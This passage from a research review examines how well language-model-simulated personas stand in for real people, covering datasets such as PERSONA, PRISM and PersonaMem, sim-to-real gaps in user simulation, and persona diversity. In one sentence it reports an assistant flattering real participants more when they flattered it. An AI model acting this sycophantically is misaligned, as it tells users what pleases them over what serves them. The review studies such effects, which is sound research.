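The result holds even if the model is told about the situation, because the situation is already an input to g. It no longer applies if the profile breaks the first assumption. For example, the line "talkative at work, quiet at home" stays the same in every situation, but it would distinguish Ana from Ben in both places. Harry and Feng accept that a profile made from a person's own responses across situations would break the assumption, and that long interviews might do so in part. So their claim that no amount of detail helps is true only of detail that doesn't show how the particular person reacts to different situations.

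The theorem also does not imply that simulated people must converge. A simulator could add enough random noise to make its population as varied as a real one without capturing how specific people differ from each other.

Harry and Feng propose choosing an "identity state", such as a withdrawn or risk-tolerant self, for each person and situation and having the model act it out. In their main test, the program chooses the state by combining fixed weights for the person with scores for the situation. These weights come from the person's general type, so they add no information about Δ, and the same limit applies.

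That test used Claude Haiku 4.5 to simulate 1,667 Reddit users, each with three posts from different forums. Stable differences between people accounted for about 1% of the variation in the real personality scores, but 91% in the scores simulated from fixed profiles. Adding the forum's name to the prompt lowered this share only to 80%, while using identity states lowered it to 29% on average. None of the three methods tracked individuals well. Their correlations with Δ were 0.026, 0.025 and 0.004, and the test could not reliably detect correlations below about 0.04.

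The 1% figure probably exaggerates how changeable people are, because software estimated each real user's personality from the words in single posts, which is a noisy method. The simulated scores were ratings the model gave directly.

In a second test, Harry and Feng simulated a survey of Black Americans about advertisements for a clinical trial. With fixed profiles, the simulation got the direction of five out of six effects right. When they added one sentence naming the advertisement's theme, it got none right, although the model was given the full advertisement both times. Guessing would get three right on average, so the first result may have been partly luck. Still, extra context doesn't guarantee a better simulation.

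### How to tell the causes apart

The explanations differ in what they predict about the usual remedies.

| Proposed cause | More detailed profiles | Larger models | Different sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward training favours typical answers | Does not remove the bias | No help if the training stays the same | Can recover some hidden answers |
| The simulator is an assistant | Does not remove the assistant's voice | No help if they are also assistants | Helps if a base model writes the candidates |
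| Profiles predict little | Helps if the details are relevant | Cannot supply missing facts | Restores variety, but not the right answer for each person |
| Profiles omit reactions to situations | Helps if they record behaviour in several situations | Cannot supply missing facts | Adds only noise |

None of these studies varies all the suspected causes at once. An experiment that did so would start with real people who had answered the same questions in several situations, twice in each. Researchers would then simulate these people with one model at three stages of training: the base model, after supervised fine-tuning, and after preference optimization. Every version would use the same prompt format and receive a short profile of each person, a longer one, and one that also described how the person had behaved in other situations.

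If reward training is the main cause, simulated people with the same profile should become more alike at the preference stage, whichever profile the model receives. If thin profiles are the main cause, adding relevant details should improve predictions about individuals at every stage. If the problem is missing context, only the record of behaviour in other situations should raise the correlation with Δ. Fine-tuning another version of the model on what users write, instead of what assistants write, would show whether the assistant role makes the simulations worse independently of the rewards. The repeated questions would separate stable differences between individuals from noise.

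## What can persona sets show about pluralistic alignment?

Castricato and colleagues built *PERSONA* to test claims about pluralistic alignment, such as claims about how many Americans an assistant suits. Later studies have reused its method.

### Where the profiles come from

Each of the 1,586 profiles starts with data from the American Community Survey, which publishes anonymized records of individual respondents. Sampling from such records can preserve the joint distribution of attributes like sex and occupation, which was wrong in NVIDIA's Korean personas.

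The survey has no questions about politics, religion or personality, so later steps supplied those entries. A program drew a level for each of the Big Five traits from published frequencies and picked core values, quirks and mannerisms from a list the team put together. GPT-4 then wrote the open-ended entries.

GPT-4 also rejected about 8.5% of the configurations as inconsistent. Many of these were probably real errors, because a program had filled in some of the fields. But a combination that came from one real person's record can't be inconsistent, so if GPT-4 rejected any of these, it removed people who exist.

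Castricato and colleagues compared histograms of individual attributes in the finished persona set with census data and found a close match. This is good evidence about age or income but weaker evidence about opinions, because politics and religion probably matter more than age or income for contested questions, and text that a model adds to a profile can shift the persona's views.

### One preference out of 317,200

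The questions come from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), which contains 8,011 conversations between 1,500 real people and 21 language models. Castricato and colleagues took the opening messages, removed very short ones and those without a question mark, and used GPT-4 to select the controversial ones, which left 3,868 questions.

Questions were deliberately paired with personas at random, so the ten-year-old girl in the set is as likely as any other persona to get a question about abortion. If each question went to the kind of person who usually asks it, a model could learn to guess users' opinions from the topic alone.

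Suppose the retired manager from the Philippines is paired with a question about working past 65. GPT-4 first answers the question without seeing her profile. It then reads the profile, criticizes its answer from her point of view and rewrites it without directly mentioning her attributes. The dataset records the rewrite as her preferred answer. Repeating this process with 200 questions for each of the 1,586 personas produced 317,200 pairs.

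Castricato and colleagues assumed that personas would prefer the rewritten answers. To check this, they had GPT-4 choose between the original and the rewrite as the persona, and it chose the rewrite 96% of the time. But GPT-4 had also written the rewrites, and they might be better for everybody. A harder test would offer the manager one answer rewritten for her and another rewritten for someone else.

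The prompts also tell GPT-4 that the person "prefers short answers" and that the new answer must be shorter than the old one, probably to stop GPT-4 from padding its rewrites. If GPT-4 followed the length instruction, a program that always picked the shorter answer would match every label in the dataset without reading the profiles.

Real people may not share this preference. In PRISM-X, the follow-up study with 530 of the PRISM participants, the odds that a participant chose an opening answer rose by 57% for each extra 100 characters. Those answers averaged only about 300 characters, so people might well prefer shorter answers when the alternative is a full page.

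The pairs also contain no direct disagreement, because each persona judges an answer written for that persona. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) used PERSONA's role-play method but had GPT-4o judge each pair of answers as 50 different users, which produced about 110,000 choices. The user profiles came from the 1,500 PRISM participants' descriptions of themselves. GPT-4o still made the choices, so any disagreement in the data comes from GPT-4o's simulation of these people.

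### What the human check measured

Castricato and colleagues also recruited 80 people to imitate 20 of the personas, four people to each. Every participant read one profile and answered ten questions by choosing the answer that the person described would prefer. The instructions told them not to use their own preferences. The team took the majority answer from three of the four participants and compared it with the models' choices, using Cohen's kappa,

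κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of questions on which two judges agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If chance agreement is 50%, agreeing on eight questions out of ten gives a kappa of 0.6, and agreeing on nine gives 0.8. Most of GPT-4's values fell in this range, although the paper also reports that Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large agreed with the participants more than GPT-4 did.

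The result shows that GPT-4 and the participants have similar ideas about what such a person would like, but not whether those ideas are right, because the participants did not have to resemble the personas they imitated. If GPT-4 and four strangers all believe the same stereotype about retired Filipino Americans, their agreement goes up. This is a concern because Wang and colleagues found that models often sound like outsiders imitating a group.

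The team also tested whether the profile affects the choices at all, by comparing choices simulated from short profiles with and without one extra attribute, such as religion. They concluded that no single attribute dominated. This is useful to know about the simulator, but the comparison is again only between simulated people.

### PERSONA Bench

PERSONA Bench uses the personas to grade assistants. An assistant answers a question, and a judge model given the persona's profile decides whether the answer still needs revision to suit that persona. Assistants given no information about the user pass about 5% of the time, almost regardless of size. They do best when they are given the profile and summarize the relevant parts before answering.

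A judge looking for ways to tailor an answer can nearly always find one, but a real user may be happy with an untailored answer. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that ordinary assistants suit only one person in twenty.

PRISM-X even found the opposite effect. Participants saw opening answers from four models without knowing which was which. They picked the generic Llama model 22% of the time, but Llama models that had received the user's demographics or a summary of their preferences only 18% of the time. The personalized answers were shorter, which explains much of the difference. These were fairly small open models with simple prompts, and personalization through prompts probably works better in frontier models. Still, a test that passes only tailored answers would have ranked the personalized models above the generic one, contrary to participants' choices.

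### The case for simulation, and the human alternatives

Castricato and colleagues simulated users so that every new model could be tested with the same ones, but PRISM-X shows that a human panel can also last for some time. After two years, 530 of the 1,500 participants returned, and 92% of these still agreed with what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave. The share who used language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%. A human panel shrinks and its members change, but real users change too, which a fixed persona set can't reflect.

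Simulated users can also answer far more questions than human participants. *Drift* (2025), which presents a method for adjusting a model's output to a user's tastes as the model writes, needed many judgments per user, so it used GPT-4 to answer an average of 7,642 questions for each of ten personas. The median PRISM participant made 19 comparisons.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) introduced Community Alignment, a larger dataset of real people's choices. The table compares it with the other two.

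| | PERSONA | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | GPT-4, for 1,586 personas | 1,500 people | 3,603 people |
| Population | US residents | English speakers born in 75 countries | Annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India |
| Comparisons | 317,200 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons per user | 200 | 19 (median) | 67 (median) |
| Prompts with at least ten judges | None for the same pair of answers | None | 2,582 |

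The last row matters for measuring disagreement. When ten people judge the same answers to the same prompt, a researcher can count how many prefer each answer. Neither of the other datasets allows this directly.

Human datasets can be unrepresentative too. PRISM's participants were online workers who skewed White, Western and educated, and the results depended on who was in the sample. Llama-7B ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than it did in the overall ranking of 21 models, and Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa.

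Kirk and colleagues also let random panels of US participants choose one model for everyone. Compared with representative panels, panels of 100 White people chose models that suited the US sample slightly better overall but suited non-White participants less well, which an average over the whole population would have hidden.

Community Alignment addresses a different problem, which is that people can only choose among the answers they see. A grieving person might want an answer that appeals to their faith, but can't choose one if every candidate is secular. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the five countries and had them choose among answers that expressed different values. They then compared these choices with the default answers of 21 models. The models' answers in English clustered around secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

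When the researchers sampled four answers from a single model, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time, on average across models. Asking for four answers that represent diverse values raised this to 60%. PERSONA's rewriting step should help similarly, because each persona gets an answer written for it. But GPT-4 wrote all the candidates, so no persona can choose an answer GPT-4 wouldn't write.

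### Simulated choices compared with real ones

PRISM-X is the most direct test of PERSONA's approach, because Kirk and colleagues followed that approach when simulating their own participants. They gave GPT-4o each person's demographics, values and wishes for AI behaviour. In one version, GPT-4o read the person's four conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations before ranking the models.

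| | Picked the participant's favourite model |
|---|---|
| Chance | 25% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o, after reading the participant's conversations | 40.1% |
| The participant's own ratings | 68.8% |

The last row shows how often participants' top-rated model was also the one they ranked first, so we should not expect even a perfect simulator to reach 100%. GPT-4o was much closer to chance than to the rate in that row.

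The simulated and real results for the four models' overall popularity were close, with a correlation of 0.98 or 0.99. However, the version that read real conversations swapped the top two models, which were nearly tied among real people. GPT-4o was also sensitive to presentation order. After its own conversations, it ranked the first model in the list best 45% of the time and the last one 7% of the time. Kirk and colleagues had randomized the order, so this bias averaged out in the totals, but it could decide the winner in a study with a fixed order.

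In a second comparison, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) trained a model in *FSPO* to infer a user's tastes from a few earlier choices. Simulated users preferred its answers to the original model's 82.6% of the time, and 50 real people did so 68.2% of the time. The improvement held with real people, but the margin above an even split fell from 33 points to 18.

One likely reason is that the simulated users were unusually predictable. Singh and colleagues had added details to the profiles until GPT-4o could choose consistently. Its repeated choices were about as uncertain as a 66–34 split before this step and about a 97–3 split afterwards. Consistent users make a model easier to train, but real people are harder to please reliably.

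Simulated users can disagree with each other more than real people do. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) compared real and simulated choices in 78 design tasks. The most popular option was the same in 53% of the tasks, and the simulated choices were usually more evenly split than the real ones. Less often, people were evenly divided while all the simulated users chose the same option.

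### How a skewed set can reverse a ranking

Errors of this kind can change which assistant appears better. Suppose that, for some question, 60% of real users prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B, but the simulated users split 90 to 10. One assistant always gives answer A. Another guesses which answer each user prefers and is right for 75% of each group.

| | Simulated users | Real users |
|---|---|---|
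| Prefer A / prefer B | 90% / 10% | 60% / 40% |
| Score of the assistant that always gives A | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Score of the assistant that adapts | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The assistant that ignores the minority scores higher in the simulation, but the one that adapts serves real users better. In general, if the adaptive assistant is right for a share a of each group, its score is a regardless of the groups' relative sizes. The other assistant's score is the share of users who prefer A. The ranking reverses whenever a lies between the simulated and real shares of users who prefer A.

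The ranking can also reverse in the other direction. If 80% of real users but only 60% of simulated users prefer A, the assistant that always gives A scores 0.80 with real users and 0.60 in the simulation, which wrongly ranks the adaptive assistant above it. The design study suggests this case isn't rare.

Reporting each group's score separately helps if the set has the wrong proportion of each group. The first assistant scores 1 among people who prefer A and 0 among people who prefer B, while the second scores 0.75 in both groups. These scores stay the same whether the minority is 10% or 40% of the set, so a developer who cares about minorities might choose the second assistant without knowing the true split.

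The 90–10 split might instead come from the simulator. Suppose 100 personas are copied from real people, 40 of whom prefer B, but the simulator makes 30 of those 40 personas prefer A. The adaptive assistant still works out what the real people would want 75% of the time. It satisfies 45 of the 60 personas who should prefer A and 7.5 of the 10 who still prefer B. It satisfies only 7.5 of the 30 changed personas, because it gives them answer B 75% of the time and the simulator marks B as wrong. Its score falls to (45 + 7.5 + 7.5) / 100 = 0.60, although it would score 0.75 with the real people. Neither reweighting the profiles nor scoring each group separately fixes this, because the simulator has put people in the wrong group.

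### Which claims survive

A persona set can help find failures even if its proportions are wrong. It only has to include the people whom the assistant fails and portray them well enough for the failure to show. *MPTA* (2025), a benchmark with personas based on real survey respondents, found that models that looked truthful and safe on average were less factual for some subgroups.

Researchers should still confirm such failures with real people, because simulations also produce effects that don't exist. *This human study did not involve human subjects* cites a replication of 156 experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. The models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

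Finding no failures is also weak evidence that an assistant is safe, because simulated users may not raise the topics on which it would fail. When the simulated users in PRISM-X chose their own topics, they tended towards subjects such as universal basic income and remote work. They largely avoided abortion, immigration and the Israel–Palestine conflict, which real participants brought up. PERSONA does better on this point because its questions come from real people.

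Persona sets are useful for checking that a method works as designed. A developer can write personas with known, conflicting preferences and see whether the method learns to tell them apart. Ten personas may be enough, and it doesn't matter how common such people are in reality. If the method fails with personas, whose preferences are more consistent than those of real users, it will probably fail with real users too. Success shows that the method can work, but not how often it will.

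Comparisons between methods are less secure. Enoch Kang (2025), in *LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking*, proves that replacing people with personas can be equivalent to changing the population, like moving a test from New York to Jakarta. This holds if and only if two conditions are met:

- The method being tested sees only the overall score, not individual responses.
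- The score depends only on what the method submits, not on which method submitted it.

Under these conditions, the personas can compare methods fairly, and a large enough panel can separate methods that differ by a given amount. But a method that wins with users in Jakarta might lose with users in New York. A judge that gives GPT-4's prose higher scores would satisfy both conditions, since it would do so no matter who submitted the prose. The proof therefore supports claims such as "method X beats method Y on this panel", but extending them to real users requires other evidence.

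The same caution applies when developers use personas to train a model on a population's values. *PLURAL* (2026) compared preference data based on real survey answers with data based on PersonaHub, using India as the test case. The researchers searched PersonaHub for the string "india", which would also match "Indiana", and found only about 1,300 personas. The survey-based data aligned a model with Indian values more effectively, and the full, much larger survey-based dataset did better still.

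Claims about the share of people an assistant serves are the least secure, because they require both a representative mix of people and choices that match what those people would choose. PERSONA provides evidence about the mix only for demographics, and its human check compared GPT-4 with people imitating the personas. PRISM can support a narrow claim of this kind. In its US sample of about 300 people, the most popular model had a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when three other randomly chosen models also answered. That figure comes from real choices, but it applies only to 21 models from 2023 and the questions those participants happened to ask.

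## What do personalization benchmarks built on personas measure?

A personalization benchmark tests whether an assistant can work out what an individual user wants and adapt its answers. Most of these benchmarks share a design. A generator model expands a short seed into a hidden profile of the user's background and preferences. A language model then writes past conversations between this user and a chatbot. The assistant under test reads the conversations, but not the full profile, and answers a new question from the user. The benchmark then checks whether the answer suits this user, using either a judge with access to the profile or an answer key based on it.

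*Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who likes pizza but later discovers a gluten allergy. If this user asks for a dinner idea, an assistant that still suggests ordinary pizza has missed the change.

The score measures how well the assistant recovers and uses what the generator model put in the profile. It is informative about real users only if they reveal their preferences in ways similar to the personas and would agree with the judge's verdicts.

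### Where the users come from

*A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts simulated users by how specific they are. The least specific is an average user with no profile. Others have a list of attributes, imitate a named person or character, or draw on one individual's records. Most personalization benchmarks use lists of attributes.

*Know Me, Respond to Me* introduces the PersonaMem benchmark, which has 20 users. GPT-4o created them by expanding descriptions of one to three sentences from PersonaHub into life histories with preferences that change over time. The assistant picks one of four answers, and the three wrong ones ignore or contradict the user's current situation. Guessing gives 25%, and the best models of early 2025 scored about 52%. On average, the 15 models tested did well at recalling why a preference had changed (72%) but poorly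 at applying what they knew to a new topic (36%), such as suggesting weekly meal deliveries to someone who likes a yoga class for its fixed schedule.

The second version, *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), has 1,000 users, which GPT-5 expanded from personas that again came from PersonaHub. The users rarely state their preferences directly. For example, one might ask for help with an email that mentions a favourite cuisine. OpenAI's models, including GPT-5, answered 37–48% of the questions correctly. A Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters reached 55% after training on 18,000 similar questions about other personas. But GPT-5 wrote the users for both training and testing, so the small model may have partly learned how GPT-5 writes preferences into emails, which could differ from how people reveal theirs.

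*WikiPersonas* uses 50 real people as personas. Tang, Akyürek and colleagues (2025) chose 11 topics on which people differ, such as diet and politics, and had GPT-4 name a famous person for each position. Bernie Sanders, for example, represents liberals. GPT-4 then wrote questions that each person might ask an AI assistant and chose the answer each would prefer. Human annotators agreed with 78% of its choices, but they too were guessing what a celebrity would like. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the 50 are a biased sample. Choosing people because they represent a position probably also makes them easier to tell apart than ordinary users.

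Even so, the models learned little about each person. Tang and colleagues gave Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, examples of each person's choices and had it describe that person's background and preferences. The word overlap between its descriptions and reference descriptions was 0.23 for the right person and 0.22 for a random one. GPT-4 did only slightly better, with 0.29 and 0.26.

Other benchmarks simulate users in less detail or base them on fewer real people. PrefEval tests 3,000 preferences on 20 topics without building a full persona around them, and PersonalLLM simulates users with different tastes using an ensemble of reward models instead of written profiles. *PersonaFeedback* (2025) began with the profiles of 20 real users and expanded them into 1,700 personas, partly by randomly combining their elements. The researchers then selected 200 of these by hand for the benchmark.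 The expansion added combinations of traits, but no information about how often those combinations occur in real people.

### Users who are too alike

If simulated users are too alike, an assistant can ignore their conversations and still score well by giving every user the same answer. In an extreme case from *What Would GPT Click* (2026), a language model played many different personas and chose where each would click first in a task that real people had also done. On average, the personas chose only 1.16 different options between them. A website designed around the most popular option would satisfy almost every persona, but not the real users, whose choices varied much more.

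Multiple-choice benchmarks can guard against this by excluding questions that a model can answer correctly without seeing the user's history, as both versions of PersonaMem do. In the second version, this and other filters removed about 70% of the questions that GPT-5 generated. The safeguard is harder to apply when a simulated user talks freely with an assistant and then rates it, because there is no answer key.

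Synthetic users in personalization benchmarks can have attributes about as varied as those of a typical sample of real users. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, had a language model list the attributes that users revealed in conversation, then measured the average distance between users' attributes. Three synthetic datasets, PrefEval, CUPID and PersonaLens, scored between 0.65 and 0.71. WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, scored 0.66, partly because many of its users talk only about coding. Its score rose to 0.74 only when the researchers selected 5,000 users for their diversity. Synthetic users with varied attributes could still respond to an assistant in much the same way.

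### Users who are too easy to read

The opposite error occurs when simulated users express their traits so strongly that a model can infer them from very little evidence. Suppose that half the users in a benchmark are planners and half are improvisers, and that the assistant has one signal to go on, such as how often a user mentions dates. In each group the signal follows a normal distribution with the same standard deviation σ, and the group means are μ₁ and μ₂. The gap in standard deviations is

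d = |μ₁ − μ₂| / σ.

The best rule is to put the cut-off halfway between the means. A user is misclassified only if their signal is more than d/2 standard deviations from their group's mean in the wrong direction, so the best possible accuracy is

Φ(d/2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

| Gap between groups (d) | Best accuracy from one signal |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% |
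| 1 | 69% |
| 2 | 84% |
| 6 | 99.9% |

Several of the simulators that Xiao and colleagues tested separated high-trait from low-trait personas by six or more, so gaps of that size are realistic for simulated users.

More evidence can make up for a small gap. Averaging n independent signals from one user divides the standard deviation by √n, which raises the effective gap to d√n. With a gap of 0.5, an assistant would need 144 independent signals to be as accurate as it would be after one signal with a gap of 6. A benchmark with exaggerated users could therefore give a perfect score to a method that would need months of conversation to do as well with a real person.

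Simulated users also reveal more about themselves in conversation than real users do. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues had a language model score, from 1 to 10, how much users repeated details from their own profiles. Real participants averaged 1.4 and simulated ones 3.6.

Stereotypes make inference easier too, because the assistant can guess a preference from the user's background without evidence about the individual. *PersonaMem-v2* tests this by giving each persona some preferences that fit its stereotype, some that contradict it and some that are neutral. It checks these labels by showing a model a preference on its own and asking what kind of person is most likely to hold it. Assistants got 48.9% of the stereotypical preferences right, 41.6% of the neutral ones and 33.0% of the anti-stereotypical ones.

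The mix of preferences can therefore affect a score about as much as the choice of model. At these rates, a benchmark with four stereotypical preferences for every one that contradicts the stereotype would give an average score of 45.7%. Reversing the proportions would lower the same assistants' average to 36.2%.

Models scored low on both versions of PersonaMem, so exaggerated traits do not make every benchmark easy. The first version's answer key also seems sound, because human annotators checked 90 questions and judged the official answer best for 90% of them. Cutting the second version's history from 128,000 tokens to 32,000 by removing irrelevant conversations did not significantly improve accuracy, so the main difficulty was interpreting the hints rather than finding them. These results come from 2025 models, and current ones may do considerably better.

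### Personas among real shoppers

*The Persona Fidelity Gap*, from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, measures how far simulated tastes are compressed by placing personas among about 268,000 people who reviewed products on Amazon. The researchers trained a Bradley–Terry model, which learns people's tastes from their preferences between items. In its basic form,

P(i over j) = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + e^(s_j)),

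where s_i is how much a person values product i. The trained model gives each reviewer a position in a space where people with similar tastes are close together. The researchers then had personas react to a range of products, converted the reactions into ratings, and placed the personas in the same space.

Some personas were free-form, while others were based on a real reviewer's history. Basing personas on real histories reduced one measure of the distance between the simulated and real populations by a factor of about 30. But on a coverage measure like the one Xiao and colleagues used, only 4.6–9.4% of real reviewers had a history-based persona nearby.

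Compression also shows up in cosine similarity, which is 1 when two people's tastes point in the same direction. Within groups, similarity was 0.94–0.99 between personas and 0.56–0.68 between matched real users. These values correspond to angles of roughly 8 to 20 degrees between personas and 47 to 56 degrees between real users.

The personas nevertheless did well on individual products, with a rank accuracy of 0.72–0.85. Accuracy can be high despite compression because people agree about many products. If 78% of people prefer the more popular item in a typical pair, personas that always choose it will be right 78% of the time, even though they all have the same taste. A recommendation system tested on such personas would gain almost nothing by treating users differently.

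The pattern held for two open-weight models and four product categories. People's tastes in products may vary more or less than their tastes in chatbot answers, so the gap may be a different size for chatbots.

### Real conversations and real verdicts

Zhang and colleagues compared synthetic and human data at three stages of personalization: extracting facts about the user, choosing which facts matter for a new question, and writing the answer.

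In the first stage, annotators checked 1,983 attributes that Llama-3.3-70B had extracted from the conversations of 47 WildChat users and 30 synthetic ones. They found problems with an additional 22% of the attributes from real conversations, compared with those from synthetic ones. The model's most common mistake was overgeneralizing, such as concluding that someone was learning French because they had once asked for a translation. It also treated the content of a task as a fact about the user, such as listing five years of marketing experience because a fictional cover letter mentioned it. The annotators agreed only modestly (a kappa of 0.31), so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

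Benchmark builders can include such traps deliberately. *PersonaMem-v2* includes some messages that express another person's preferences. Assistants were right about users' own preferences 42% of the time, but only 17.5% of the time when they had to distinguish the user's preferences from someone else's.

In the second stage, the language models marked 20–40% more attributes as relevant than human annotators did. In the third, annotators judged personalized answers no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases, though personalization improved the answer in a substantial minority. Language models acting as judges gave personalized answers inflated scores. The annotators did not know the users whose conversations they read, so they may have missed improvements that the users would have noticed.

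*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada et al., 2026) tested personalization with real users as well as synthetic ones. The paper introduces MyScholarQA, a research tool that infers a scientist's interests from a selection of papers, suggests ways to tailor a report, and then writes it. In the first evaluation, each synthetic user was a set of papers with the same first author, and a language model served as the judge. The judge preferred personalized suggestions to generic ones 91–95% of the time, depending on the model that wrote the suggestions. But five people who tried an early version liked both kinds about equally.

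The team then interviewed 21 users for 90 minutes each. The users were satisfied with 73% of the tool's profiles, suggestions and reports, but they identified nine kinds of error that the automatic evaluation had missed. For example, some profiles overstated the user's expertise, and some tailored suggestions strayed from the question. Balepur and colleagues also had language models predict the users' verdicts, but none did better than always predicting the most common one. A useful judge should beat that baseline, although doing so is fairly hard when most verdicts are favourable.

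Only two of 31 papers on personalization at the 2025 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics included a study with real end users. Eighteen used synthetic user data, and 17 used language models as judges.

### Do simulated users rank assistants as people do?

Simulated users can give scores that are too high and still rank assistants correctly, if every assistant benefits equally.

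In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play airline and retail customers in the 165 tasks of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. They also ran the same agent with 31 simulators in place of the people. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. As simulators, most general-purpose models made the agent look better than it did with people. The simulated customers gave more information at the start, were more polite, and complained less when something went wrong. Seshadri and colleagues had also found that simulated and human success rates for US participants differed by an average of 15 points on the retail tasks when they grouped the tasks by difficulty.

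More capable models were not reliably better at simulating people. Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of similarity to people into an index from 0 to 100. Different groups of human participants scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. GPT-4o mini slightly outscored GPT-4o. Rewriting GPT-5-mini's prompt to correct known differences from people made some features more human but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6 on a subset of 50 tasks.

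τ-bench's automatic scores also differed from the human customers' judgments. Of the interactions that τ-bench marks as failures, the customers considered 71% successful, and of those it marks as successes, they considered a third unsuccessful or only partly successful. Replacing the simulator with real people would therefore not be enough to make the benchmark measure what customers care about.

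Most of this study used a single agent, so it can't show whether simulators and people would rank different agents in the same order. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly with 909 real conversations between 107 people and nine assistants, which tutored them in maths or helped them write a document. GPT-4o then repeated the task in each person's place, using a profile based on that person's own conversation.

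The ratings were divided into 27 groups, one for each assistant at each difficulty level or with each document type. For simulators with detailed profiles, the rank correlation between simulated and human ratings was 0.77 for maths tutoring and 0.70 for writing, compared with 0.61 and 0.55 for simulators without them. The profiles contained up to 29 features of a person's style, such as how long their messages were and whether they asked for clarification. These features come from observing the person, so the results may not apply to personas that a model invents.

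The correlation for writing is also easier to achieve than it looks. People rated seven of the nine assistants about equally and the two Phi-3 models lower. If the Phi-3 models filled the bottom six of the 27 places in both rankings and the simulator ordered the other 21 at random, the expected correlation would be about 0.52. Much of the agreement could therefore come from identifying two weak assistants, which is useful but doesn't help a developer choose between two good ones.

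Dou and colleagues later used simulators to rate 18 assistants, and 17 of the assistants scored between 8.82 and 9.10 out of 10 for their interaction with users during writing. Differences this small may be weak evidence of which assistant people would prefer.

PRISM-X shows why close comparisons matter for personalization. Its two best models were both fine-tuned on PRISM participants' earlier ratings, one adapted to each person's own ratings and the other trained on everyone's ratings pooled together. Real participants rated the individually adapted model only 1.5 points higher on a 100-point scale. Simulated users who read real conversations ranked these two models in the opposite order, reversing the one comparison that isolates the benefit of adapting to the individual.

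Longer conversations may add to the error because the assistant reacts to the user. When real participants became more flattering, the assistant tended to flatter them more in its next turn, but it flattered simulated users less when they did the same. A test of whether an assistant becomes more sycophantic over time could therefore give the wrong result even if the simulated users' first messages were realistic.

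### Where simulated users remain useful

The clearest advantage of simulated users is their low cost. In *SimulatorArena*, a conversation with a real person cost $5.33 for maths tutoring and $6.50 for writing, while one with the best simulators cost about ten cents. A developer can afford to test a system with simulated users after every change, which is rarely possible with people.

Simulated users can also suggest which people a product might serve poorly. *PersonaEval* (Liu, Wen et al., 2026), a system released in August, connected personas from NVIDIA's Nemotron set to surveys, chatbots and a shopping website. Each application got the 50 personas with the most relevant profiles. A chatbot that recommends beauty products got good ratings from personas with everyday needs but lower ones from personas of salon workers and nail professionals, who wanted ingredient details or professional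 suppliers. A developer could check this result with a few real salon workers.

Liu and colleagues did not compare the ratings with those of real users. Human judges checked whether each persona behaved consistently with its profile, and the scores were high, but a persona can be consistent without being realistic. The team calls for future work to calibrate the simulations against human data and describes real user studies as the most reliable way to measure human experience.

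Training an assistant on simulated users can also benefit real ones. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, trained an assistant that offers help without being asked, such as reminders. The training data simulated a week of daily life for each of 1,000 personas, and from it the assistant learned when people welcome an interruption and how much control they want to keep. It then used simple feedback to adapt to each user. In a study with 34 people, participants more often preferred the personalized assistant's responses, and their satisfaction and trust grew over several sessions. The study was small and used scenarios instead of everyday life, but it tested the assistant with real people rather than with the personas used for training.

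Zhou and colleagues recommend a similar division of labour for benchmarks. Researchers would use simulators to compare many agents, then repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain with people, and report whether the agents' ranking stayed the same.

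## How can persona sets be made more varied and more representative?

Improving a persona set first requires choosing between matching how common each kind of person is (density matching) and including every kind (support coverage). *Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026) argues that density matching is the wrong goal for stress tests, because rare users cause many of the critical failures but leaving them out barely affects how well a set matches the population.

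One of their examples is the customers of food delivery apps in London. A developer checking whether the app's assistant ever recommends a dangerous meal should deliberately add a customer with a severe nut allergy. A developer estimating how many customers would use a new feature should give that persona a very small weight.

| Use of the persona set | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Finding users whom an assistant fails | Coverage |
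| Seeding varied training data | Coverage |
| Testing whether an assistant adapts to individuals | Coverage, with realistic differences between users |
| Estimating what share of a population an assistant suits | Density matching |
| Training on a population's preferences | Density matching |
| Comparing results between subgroups | Enough members of each subgroup, in the right mix within it |

Researchers have developed one method for making persona sets more varied and another for making them more representative. Both involve evaluating a set by its personas' answers, so the results depend on the simulator model as well as the profiles.

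### Searching for coverage

Paglieri and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, searched for a program that can write a varied persona set for any situation. The program takes a description of the situation and the axes along which people should differ, usually two or three. For elderly residents of a Japanese village in 2010, the axes are community cohesion, use of technology and adherence to tradition.

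The program first has a language model sketch each persona and assign it a position on the axes. The model does this one persona at a time, which helps it avoid repeating itself. It then expands all the sketches into full personas in parallel, which is faster.

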